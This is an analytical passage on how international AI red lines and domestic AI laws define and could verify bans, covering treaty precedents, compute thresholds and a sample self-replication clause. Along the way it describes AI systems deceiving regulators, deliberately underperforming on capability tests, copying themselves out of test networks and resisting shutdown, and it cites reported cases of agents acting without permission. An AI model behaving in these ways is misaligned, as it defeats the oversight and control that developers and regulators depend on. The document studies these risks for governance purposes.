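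The ozone and climate treaties both began with a vague aim and a pollutant that was easy to name, so neither feature can explain why the ozone talks reached a binding agreement, the Montreal Protocol, so much faster. Negotiators can name CFCs and carbon dioxide exactly because each is a particular molecule, but they cannot name an AI capability that way. Two cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered.

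### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, used the framework method for its 2024 AI convention. Negotiations took about two years.

Disagreement about what counts as AI did not delay the treaty for long, because the drafters borrowed a definition that the OECD had adopted in November 2023. The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions (Council of Europe, 2024). In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) described this wording as precise but abstract enough to survive changes in technology, and allowed each party to specify it further in domestic law. The drafters acknowledged in the same report that the term "democratic institutions and processes", which the parties must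 protect, has no commonly agreed definition. They listed only typical features, such as free elections and independent courts.

The exemptions matter more than the definitions. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many proposed red lines concern military AI or what developers do with their most capable models before release, so the exemptions exclude much of what campaigners want to control.

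Public authorities and companies working for them must follow the treaty's principles. Each party chooses whether to apply the principles directly to other companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway chose to apply them directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its own AI Act.

The treaty does not prohibit any AI system or use. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the explanatory report, each party decides both which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them. The Council of Europe's public summary nevertheless uses the phrase "red lines" for bans that national authorities may choose to introduce.

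The treaty does not yet bind anyone. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. The signatories had already accepted the wording, so disputed terms probably do not explain why they have been slow to ratify.

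Missing definitions did influence the form of the treaty. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) reports that the Council's 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed legal obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first reason resembles the technical explanation for the missing red lines, but here it led governments to choose a looser treaty rather than abandon the effort.

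The weak rules for companies had more to do with politics. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found from interviews that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. American officials had no comprehensive domestic AI law to guide them, did not want to get ahead of Congress, and pushed for a treaty that covered only public uses of AI. The Europeans could give way because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless, and many EU governments preferred a treaty with many members to a stricter one.

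Civil society groups had asked for explicit bans on unacceptable uses, according to Hoxtell. The negotiators could have found wording for some of these bans, since the EU's AI Act, completed that same spring, bans several AI practices by name. This suggests that the treaty lacks bans because governments did not want them rather than because lawyers could not draft them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the drafting sessions were confidential and, as Stoyanova notes, the public records of the plenary sessions do not show what individual states argued.

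The treaty is also a limited precedent for an agreement between rivals. China took no part in the negotiations, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022. Officials in the Biden administration saw the treaty as a possible tool for competing with China.

### Does ambiguity only postpone the disagreement?

A sceptic could accept all these precedents and still say that they do not help with red lines. Open wording may get a treaty signed, but the parties will argue over what it means later, when one accuses another of a violation. They can tolerate that in a treaty about general aims, but under a prohibition, governments and companies' engineers need to know when to stop.

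The record partly supports this. Resolution 1441 postponed a dispute, and the parties to the Vienna Convention did not have to stop producing CFCs until a protocol listed the chemicals and set percentage cuts. But postponement helped the ozone layer, because governments had a forum to negotiate in when the evidence became alarming. And the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons without listing agents or setting quantities, yet its meaning has caused much less trouble than its enforcement.

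Canfil (2026) suggests in *Convergent Flexibility* that imprecise rules work better when their terms are general rather than vague. A vague term, such as "dangerous", has unclear boundaries, while a general term covers a broad category whose members are fairly easy to recognise. If a park bans "horse-drawn carriages", the first motorist can drive in legally, but if it bans "vehicles", almost everyone will agree that the ban covers cars.

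Canfil tested the idea on 450 advanced law students and lawyers, who competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing legal advice. They read a fictional treaty that limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and had to say whether a new satellite counted towards the limit. Canfil randomly varied whether the treaty's definition was specific or more general, and whether the satellite was ordinary or had a new kind of orbit. Some participants advised a neutral registration office, while others advised the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it.

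Under the specific definition, participants readily restricted the ordinary satellite but tended to allow the novel one, a large difference on the seven-point answer scale. Under the general definition, they tended to restrict both. Working for the interested government made no statistically significant difference to their conclusions, but in their reasons they wrote more about the government's credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text.

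The experiment supports general wording more than vague wording. The looser version of the treaty mixed the two, so the results do not isolate the effect of vagueness. The participants were also advisers rather than rulers, and a real government can ignore its lawyers' advice.

Canfil's historical example of a treaty that was too specific, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, is unconvincing. Canfil concludes that the other parties could not find Russia in breach after attackers used novichok in England in 2018, because the convention's lists did not yet include that nerve agent. But the convention also has a general purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so a nerve agent made for killing people was illegal even if unlisted. The lists mainly determine what governments must declare and inspectors check.

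### Whether an openly worded red line would constrain anyone

Canfil's distinction suggests that "no AI system may authorise a nuclear launch" would be a better red line than "no dangerous use of AI in nuclear command". The first is general and would apply even to kinds of AI that nobody has invented yet. The second would let each government declare its own system safe.

The general purpose criterion would be less effective for AI models than for biological agents. The quantity of a biological agent often reveals its purpose, as a tonne of anthrax would, but a general-purpose AI model has no comparable indicator. A model that could help design a pathogen might also help design a vaccine, so its developer would always have a peaceful justification for building it. The criterion would work better for uses of AI, such as planning a chemical attack. It would not help much with systems that escape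 human control, because their developers may have had only peaceful purposes.

A rule without an exact definition also constrains a government more when others have a say in what it means. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention interpret Article I together, whereas Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty lets each party judge for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. A red line written that way would constrain only governments that already intended to respect it, because any other government could judge a controversial use compatible and continue it.

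A shared interpretation of a treaty can restrain even a powerful state that disputes it. In 1975, after an international outcry over its use of tear gas in Vietnam, the United States renounced most battlefield use of the gas. It was joining the Geneva Protocol at the time but still denied that the Protocol covered tear gas. Canfil attributes the concession to officials' fear that other countries would brand Americans as lawbreakers. Tear gas was useful for clearing tunnels but offered no decisive advantage in the Cold War. A government that expected a forbidden AI system to give it a lasting lead over its rivals would have much more reason to accept being called a lawbreaker.

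## How precisely the proposed AI red lines can be defined

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval, gain undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their designers and regulators about any of this. The Global Call for AI Red Lines later published a longer list of examples, which adds AI control of nuclear launches, undisclosed impersonation of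 humans and systems that nobody can shut down.

Governments could turn some of these proposals into treaty clauses with little extra drafting, but others name a danger and give no way to tell when a developer has reached it.

### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and inputs

A red line can forbid a use of AI, a behaviour, a capability or an input. A use is something people do with a system, a behaviour is something the system does, and a capability is something the system could do if somebody tried hard enough to make it. An input is something used to make a model, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in its training. To keep AI out of biological warfare, for example, governments could ban people from planning attacks with it, require models to refuse requests for help, ban models that are able to help, or ban training above a certain amount of compute.

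Advocates often don't distinguish behaviour from capability. The Global Call, for example, describes its red lines on behaviours as limits on "what the AI systems can do". But a model that refuses every request for weapons advice may still have the dangerous capability, and a user might expose it by retraining the model to stop refusing.

Uses are usually the easiest to define, because lawyers have long experience of describing human conduct. A behaviour is a definite event that a computer log can record, but a ban on it covers every situation the system might ever encounter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Whether a device is a landmine is a yes-or-no question, but capabilities come in degrees, and a model can be slightly better than last year's at planning an attack. Passing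 a capability test shows that a model has the capability, but failing one doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may have been unskilled or the model may have held back on purpose.

Inputs are the easiest to measure, because a developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins. But the computation itself is harmless, so limiting it is useful only to the extent that it correlates with the capability that governments fear.

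Existing rules also ban uses more often than capabilities or outcomes. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, counted 127 prohibitions in jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Of these, 90 concerned uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes, and none set a threshold at which a capability becomes illegal. Lawmakers may have favored bans on uses because capabilities are hard to define, or because they could fit such bans into the criminal and online safety laws they already had.

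### Nuclear launch and impersonation

The Global Call would bar governments from letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons or make "critical command-and-control decisions". A government could test its own compliance with the first ban by tracing every route from a launch order to a weapon and checking that none works without an authorised person's decision.

The ban is harder to apply when an AI warning system recommends a launch without showing the radar data behind its warning, and an officer has only a few minutes to respond. The officer makes the decision but has little basis for rejecting the recommendation. The phrase "critical command-and-control decisions" might cover that warning system, the choice of targets, both or neither. Removing the phrase would leave a narrower ban with very little ambiguity.

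The campaign's red line on impersonation covers systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI. Testers can hold thousands of conversations with a chatbot, ask in different ways whether it is human and count the false answers. Partial disclosure is harder to judge. A company may mention the AI only in terms of service that few customers read, or a person may sign an email that an AI wrote in full.

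The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes a stricter version, in which a system must never claim to be a real person or suggest that it has a physical presence. This would also forbid role play that a user has asked for, even though it deceives nobody. Governments would need to decide whether to ban only deception or all such claims, and how prominent a disclosure must be, but neither decision requires new research.

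### Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks

Under the IDAIS statement, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The Global Call drops "substantially" and would ban the deployment of systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons. Taken literally, this wording covers a search engine or a chemistry tutor. According to the campaign, developers of leading models already on sale in 2025 rated their models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high, so the ban may have covered those models too. The IDAIS wording is better, but both lists also prohibit AI systems from violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which bind states, not software.

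Researchers can measure how much AI increases people's abilities with an uplift study, which compares people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone. The Future Society reports that participants at the London meeting on red lines suggested this method for assessing manipulation. It would also work for weapons if researchers replaced the dangerous steps with harmless ones.

How much a model appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task unaided, 10% complete it with last year's model and 15% with a new one. The new model triples the unaided success rate but raises the rate people could already achieve with last year's model by only half. If regulators compare each model only with its predecessor, a series of small permitted increases could add up to a very large one. Another hard case is a model that helps trained biologists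 a great deal and novices hardly at all. Governments have yet to decide how much help is substantial, for whom, and compared with what.

On cyberattacks, IDAIS would ban any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Defenders need much the same ability to find weaknesses in their own networks, so this ban would deprive them of it too. The Global Call instead targets the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Its examples include agents that carry out every stage of an attack on a well-defended target without human help. Testers could give an agent a replica of a power company's network and see whether it reaches the controls.

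The term "uncontrolled release" is less clear. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download would qualify, but it is uncertain whether selling access to anyone with a credit card, with filters that sometimes fail, would too. The campaign also lists AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". By that standard, the same model could be illegal while companies repair their software slowly and become legal once they speed up, so a developer could not tell from tests of the model alone whether it had crossed the line.

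### Self-improvement, power-seeking and shutdown

IDAIS would not let an AI system improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", while the Global Call requires only authorisation. If a manager approved a month-long run in which an AI redesigned its own training without further help, the run would meet the Global Call's requirement but not IDAIS's. A company could probably meet both by having an employee approve and enter each change without understanding it.

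AI companies have tried to measure the pace of improvement instead of the human role in it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and helped lead the red lines campaign, points to OpenAI's safety framework for more exact wording. One of its thresholds is crossed when an improvement as large as a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. In 2025 Anthropic used growth in effective training compute, a measure that also counts gains in efficiency. Anthropic estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year and set the threshold at two years' growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). Regulators could confirm that OpenAI's threshold had been crossed only after months of very fast progress. Anthropic's could also apply to projected growth, which would give earlier warning but be easier to dispute.

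Some of the experts in London wanted to ban online learning, in which a system keeps updating its weights while people use it. Testers could check for this fairly easily, but the ban would cover a spam filter that adjusts to new mail and would not cover a company that uses AI to design its next model from scratch.

Power-seeking is even harder to define. The OECD.AI article suggests banning actions that give a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but this might include installing useful software. The IDAIS line on deception is hard to verify, because a system that consistently misled its regulators would pass their tests.

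The Global Call's red line on shutdown would ban the development of systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". An operator can hold unannounced drills and time how long every running copy takes to stop. But a drill cannot fully reproduce a loss of control, because the people running the drill still control the system.

The wording also seems to rule out publishing any model's weights, since the developer cannot shut down copies that other people run. The campaign does not say whether it intends this. Governments would have to decide what "immediately" means for a system that helps run a hospital or a power grid, where an abrupt shutdown might kill people.

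### Superintelligence and the use of compute limits

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement gives conditions for lifting the ban but no way to tell which systems the ban covers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft also defines superintelligence in a way that can't be tested, as AI able to destroy humanity, but it relies mainly on limits that inspectors can measure.

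The draft counts training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It measures computing hardware in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
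| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The limits on chips and training complement each other. Sixteen H100s, running at half their full speed with low-precision numbers, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A group with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore reach the monitored level of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

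The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think governments could stop people from using these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications.

If a developer exceeds these numerical limits without permission, the treaty presumes that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended or what the finished system could have done.

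Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they note that no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a cautious limit, not because anything special happens at that amount of compute. The limit would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was plainly not superintelligent. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

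The draft's restrictions on research also depend on an undefined end state, artificial superintelligence (ASI). Developers could stay under the compute limits and still make more capable models with better algorithms, so the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. This includes significantly better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training them outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

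Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a more efficient training method advances materially toward superintelligence. The draft leaves such judgments to a technical body, which would classify research as controlled or prohibited and answer researchers' questions about the boundary. The body would also keep a list of approved techniques for monitored training runs. Inspectors could compare the code with the list, which is much easier than judging how close a new technique comes to superintelligence.

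### Drafting a ban on self-replication

According to the OECD.AI article, unauthorised self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking because copying involves identifiable actions. The ban would still need substantial drafting, as the two versions of a sample clause below show. Both are illustrations and do not come from any treaty or proposal.

> **Illustration: first draft**
>
> No party shall operate, or let anyone under its jurisdiction operate, an AI system that copies itself without human authorisation.

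Cloud companies use autoscaling, which starts extra copies of a model when demand rises and stops them when it falls, without a human approving each copy. If a ban on copying AI systems without human approval requires approval for each copy, it prohibits many ordinary AI services. If a general instruction counts as approval, those services are legal, but an agent told to "keep the service running" may also copy itself to another company's computers when its own fail.

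Suppose a criminal releases an AI worm, an agent that spreads by breaking into one computer after another. The clause ought to ban it, but the criminal could argue that a human had authorised the copying. The agent might also keep its weights on one server and install only a small program on each victim's computer to call the model remotely. The draft does not make clear whether such an agent has copied "itself".

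Researchers might put a model in a sealed test network and leave a password to a second server where the model can find it. The model might then use the password to copy its weights to that server. If the copying breaks the treaty, laboratories have a reason not to run the test. If the researchers authorised the copying by setting up the test, it does not count as unauthorised replication, even though it is the behaviour they were testing for.

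> **Illustration: second draft**
>
> 1. No party shall operate, or let anyone under its jurisdiction operate, an AI system that reproduces itself without authorisation.
> 2. A system reproduces itself if its actions start another instance that can continue working after the original stops, whether the new instance uses copied weights or calls a model on another computer.
> 3. Only a person responsible for the computers that will run the new instances may authorise them. That person must specify the location, maximum number of instances and end date in advance. An AI system may not grant or change an authorisation.
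> 4. Reproduction during a test does not breach this article if the test network has no outside connection, the tester has notified the national authority in advance, and the tester deletes every copy and reports the result within 72 hours.

Under the second draft, ordinary autoscaling is legal because the provider's own software, not the AI system, starts the copies. If the provider lets an AI agent manage the servers, the agent may start copies up to the maximum an engineer has set, but may not raise that maximum. The worm is illegal because the owners of the infected computers never agreed to it, regardless of what the criminal wanted or where the weights are. The researchers may run their test, and the authorities learn the result.

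An escape from the test network would breach the clause. This could easily happen. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, in ten evaluation runs, of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people. Governments would have to choose between harsh penalties for an escape, which might discourage testing, and lenient ones, which would let a careless laboratory call any escape an experiment.

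The second draft still has gaps. An agent might train a new model instead of copying itself. IDAIS would forbid this if the new system had "similar or greater abilities", but someone would then have to measure how similar the abilities are. An AI might also mislead the person who authorises the copying. Finally, the draft bans a behaviour, while both lists of red lines would ban the capability, so under the draft a developer could legally build a model able to spread across the internet, as long as it did not do so.

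### Exact wording before talks or after them

Advocates disagree about when to settle such details. IDAIS called for methods to operationalise its red lines before there is a meaningful risk that any system will cross them. One critic of the Global Call went further, arguing in an online discussion that a red line needs an identifiable trigger for government action and that the campaign's examples had none. Without a trigger, the critic argued, signatories might have believed they were supporting very different policies, and would quarrel when they found out.

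Segerie replied that exact wording is "pretty finicky" and that negotiators have to work it out in dedicated talks. Segerie thought that naming specific red lines in the public statement would probably have killed the project. Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and Segerie thought some versions would have done more harm than good. Segerie also wrote that a treaty need not contain the technical details, because an expert body could set them and update them as the science changed.

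Segerie accepts that a threshold may be arbitrary. Segerie argues that regulators of nuclear power and aviation can choose a maximum chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, even though a figure ten times higher or lower would be no more arbitrary. This argument is convincing when people agree on what to measure but disagree about the number. It is less convincing for AI self-improvement, where they have not agreed whether to measure the speed of progress, the size of each improvement or the role of humans.

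The campaign's choice left governments without a finished clause to accept or reject, so uncertainty about wording may have contributed a little to the lack of an agreement. But the vagueness was partly deliberate, because a broad statement attracted more signatories. By the end of 2025, governments that wanted exact wording could have started from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which had numbers, definitions and procedures. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

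### Which lines lack a definition and which lack only a decision

A red line needs only a decision if people know what to measure but have not chosen how much to allow or which cases to include. It still lacks a definition if they do not know what to measure, or if the only relevant test is too dangerous to run.

| Red line | What it forbids | Observable test | Hard case | Point in dispute | What is missing |
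|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Use | Does any route to launch work without a human decision? | Officer with minutes to judge an AI warning | Whether to include warning and targeting | Decision |
| Undisclosed impersonation | Use or behaviour | False answers when users ask whether it is human | Disclosure only in the terms of service | Role play; prominence of disclosure | Decision |
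| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Capability | Uplift study | Model that helps experts but not novices | Amount of help and basis for comparison | Mostly a decision |
| Uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents | Capability and release | Unaided attack on a replica network | Paid access with imperfect filters | Meaning of "uncontrolled" | Mostly a decision |
| Unauthorised self-replication | Behaviour or capability | New instances outside set limits | Agent that trains a similar model | Successor models; escapes from tests | Decision, except for successors |
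| Unauthorised self-improvement | Behaviour or capability | Speed of progress, though only as a partial guide | Employee who approves changes without understanding them | What counts as improvement and as human control | Definition |
| Systems that cannot be shut down | Capability | Timed shutdown drill | Model with published weights | Scope; meaning of "immediately" | Partly a definition |
| Superintelligence | Capability, with inputs as a substitute | None that is safe; training compute as a substitute | Capable model trained below the limit | Compute limit; which research to ban | Definition, but a substitute exists |

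The bans on nuclear launch by AI, undisclosed impersonation and direct self-replication are defined precisely enough that they could be drafted as treaty text now. For weapons and cyberattacks, scientists can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but governments would still have to decide how much help to tolerate. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, calls the limit of acceptable risk "a judgement about what a society is willing to accept".

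Self-improvement is the hardest red line to define, because companies already use AI to improve AI and no one has found a natural cutoff. Governments could use compute limits to restrict superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, if they were willing to ban some harmless models as well. A missing definition is therefore a plausible obstacle to a ban on self-improvement, but it does not explain why governments have no binding ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

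## What domestic AI laws show about definability

Legislatures have already defined many of the things that the technical explanation treats as undefinable. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that specify which AI models count as the most advanced, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, or which AI practices are illegal. But most of these definitions trigger a duty to publish or report something, and a definition that is good enough for that purpose may be too rough for a ban.

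### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition excludes a huge weather model because it is specialised, and a small chatbot because its training took too few operations.

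"Catastrophic risk" took more drafting. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than $1 billion of property damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

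The definition specifies what a model's help should be compared with, which the proposed red lines do not. Information does not count if people could find it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that last year's model was nearly as helpful.

Other parts of the law are less exact. It defines how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so a developer has to decide whether a one-in-1,000 chance is "material". It also doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous, and instead requires each large developer to set, publish and follow its own thresholds for them. Lawmakers had worked on a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" but merged it into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

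New York at first went further, then weakened its law. The original RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The Act also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on a frontier model's output.

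Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, became law in March 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions and does not ban unreasonably risky models. It does forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and anyone can check whether a company has filed one.

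The repeal is weak evidence that the ban was too vague to use. According to Davis Polk, Hochul's condition was consistency with California, and no court got to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Courts regularly apply words like that to drivers and manufacturers, although they can compare those cases with many past accidents.

Illinois copied the same definitions into SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028.

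The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold settles most cases with little effort, and officials can correct the result when it misclassifies a model.

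| Law | Applies from | Compute threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Money damage | Revenue test | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $500 million for the main duties | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in compute costs | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | None | Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk; safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours |
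| New York RAISE Act, amended | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $500 million for the main duties | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours; file before operating |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $500 million for the main duties | As in New York, plus independent audits |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | None | None | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
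| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025; two further bans added in July 2026 | None | None | None | None | Ban |

Lawmakers chose these numbers, and none of them marks a natural boundary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law lowered it to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

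### How to estimate training compute

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer can tell whether a model exceeds it. The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter takes about four more.

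Take a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nine times the EU's threshold but 10% below the one in the three American states. The model would therefore be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model under the state laws. If the developer then used another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the state laws would apply.

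Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both thresholds. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and SB 53 does not specify whether that computation counts toward its threshold.

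These uncertainties matter only near the threshold. A developer chooses N and D in advance, so it can usually tell before training whether a law will apply. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, since a fixed number can go out of date. The agency must favor definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

### The EU's prohibited practices

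Article 5 of the AI Act is the best evidence that legislators can define AI practices precisely enough to ban them. It originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and using only people's personality or profile to predict that they will commit crimes. Companies that break a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an unofficial online guide to the Act.

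The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The drafters faced the same difficulty as people who write AI red lines, because a general image generator may be able to do these things even if nobody designed it to. They dealt with it by restricting sale and use rather than banning the capability itself. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. Nor may it sell one from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless the system has adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

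The regulation's preamble then addresses hard cases. Medical imaging and virtual fitting rooms are legal if the person consents. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish bodies or changes to the background of an existing picture. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent illegal material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Testers may try to make a system produce such material to check its compliance.

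Negotiators could adapt this structure for a red line on biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company could build a capable model but could release it only with safeguards that work against foreseeable misuse. This would not prevent harm from a model that is dangerous before release, such as one that might escape during testing.

When the European Commission consulted EU governments in May 2025, most saw no need to change the list of bans, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). By March 2026, France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia were threatening to block the whole amending law, and EU countries added a ban on sexual deepfakes to their joint position at the last minute, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*. The final text was ready by July.

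In this case governments had a detailed definition four months after deciding they wanted a ban. But they had advantages that negotiators of an AI treaty would lack, because the harm was already common and existing EU criminal law supplied part of the definition.

One EU government suggested a ban closer to the proposed red lines, on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws already seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for further monitoring. It did not object that such a ban would be impossible to define.

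### How vague words become usable

Article 5 still contains plenty of vague language. For example, an engineer could not write a test for its ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after they began to apply. The guidelines clarify, for example, the ban on emotion recognition at work. The Act exempts medical and safety uses, but an employer might still wonder what counts as recognising an emotion. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry. It may analyse its customers' voices, because the ban protects workers and students, although other rules apply. Software that judges mood only from written text falls outside the ban because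 it does not use biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software may also detect that a pilot is tired, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

These examples do not cover every case. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the guidelines are not binding. National regulators make the first decisions, companies can challenge them in court, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

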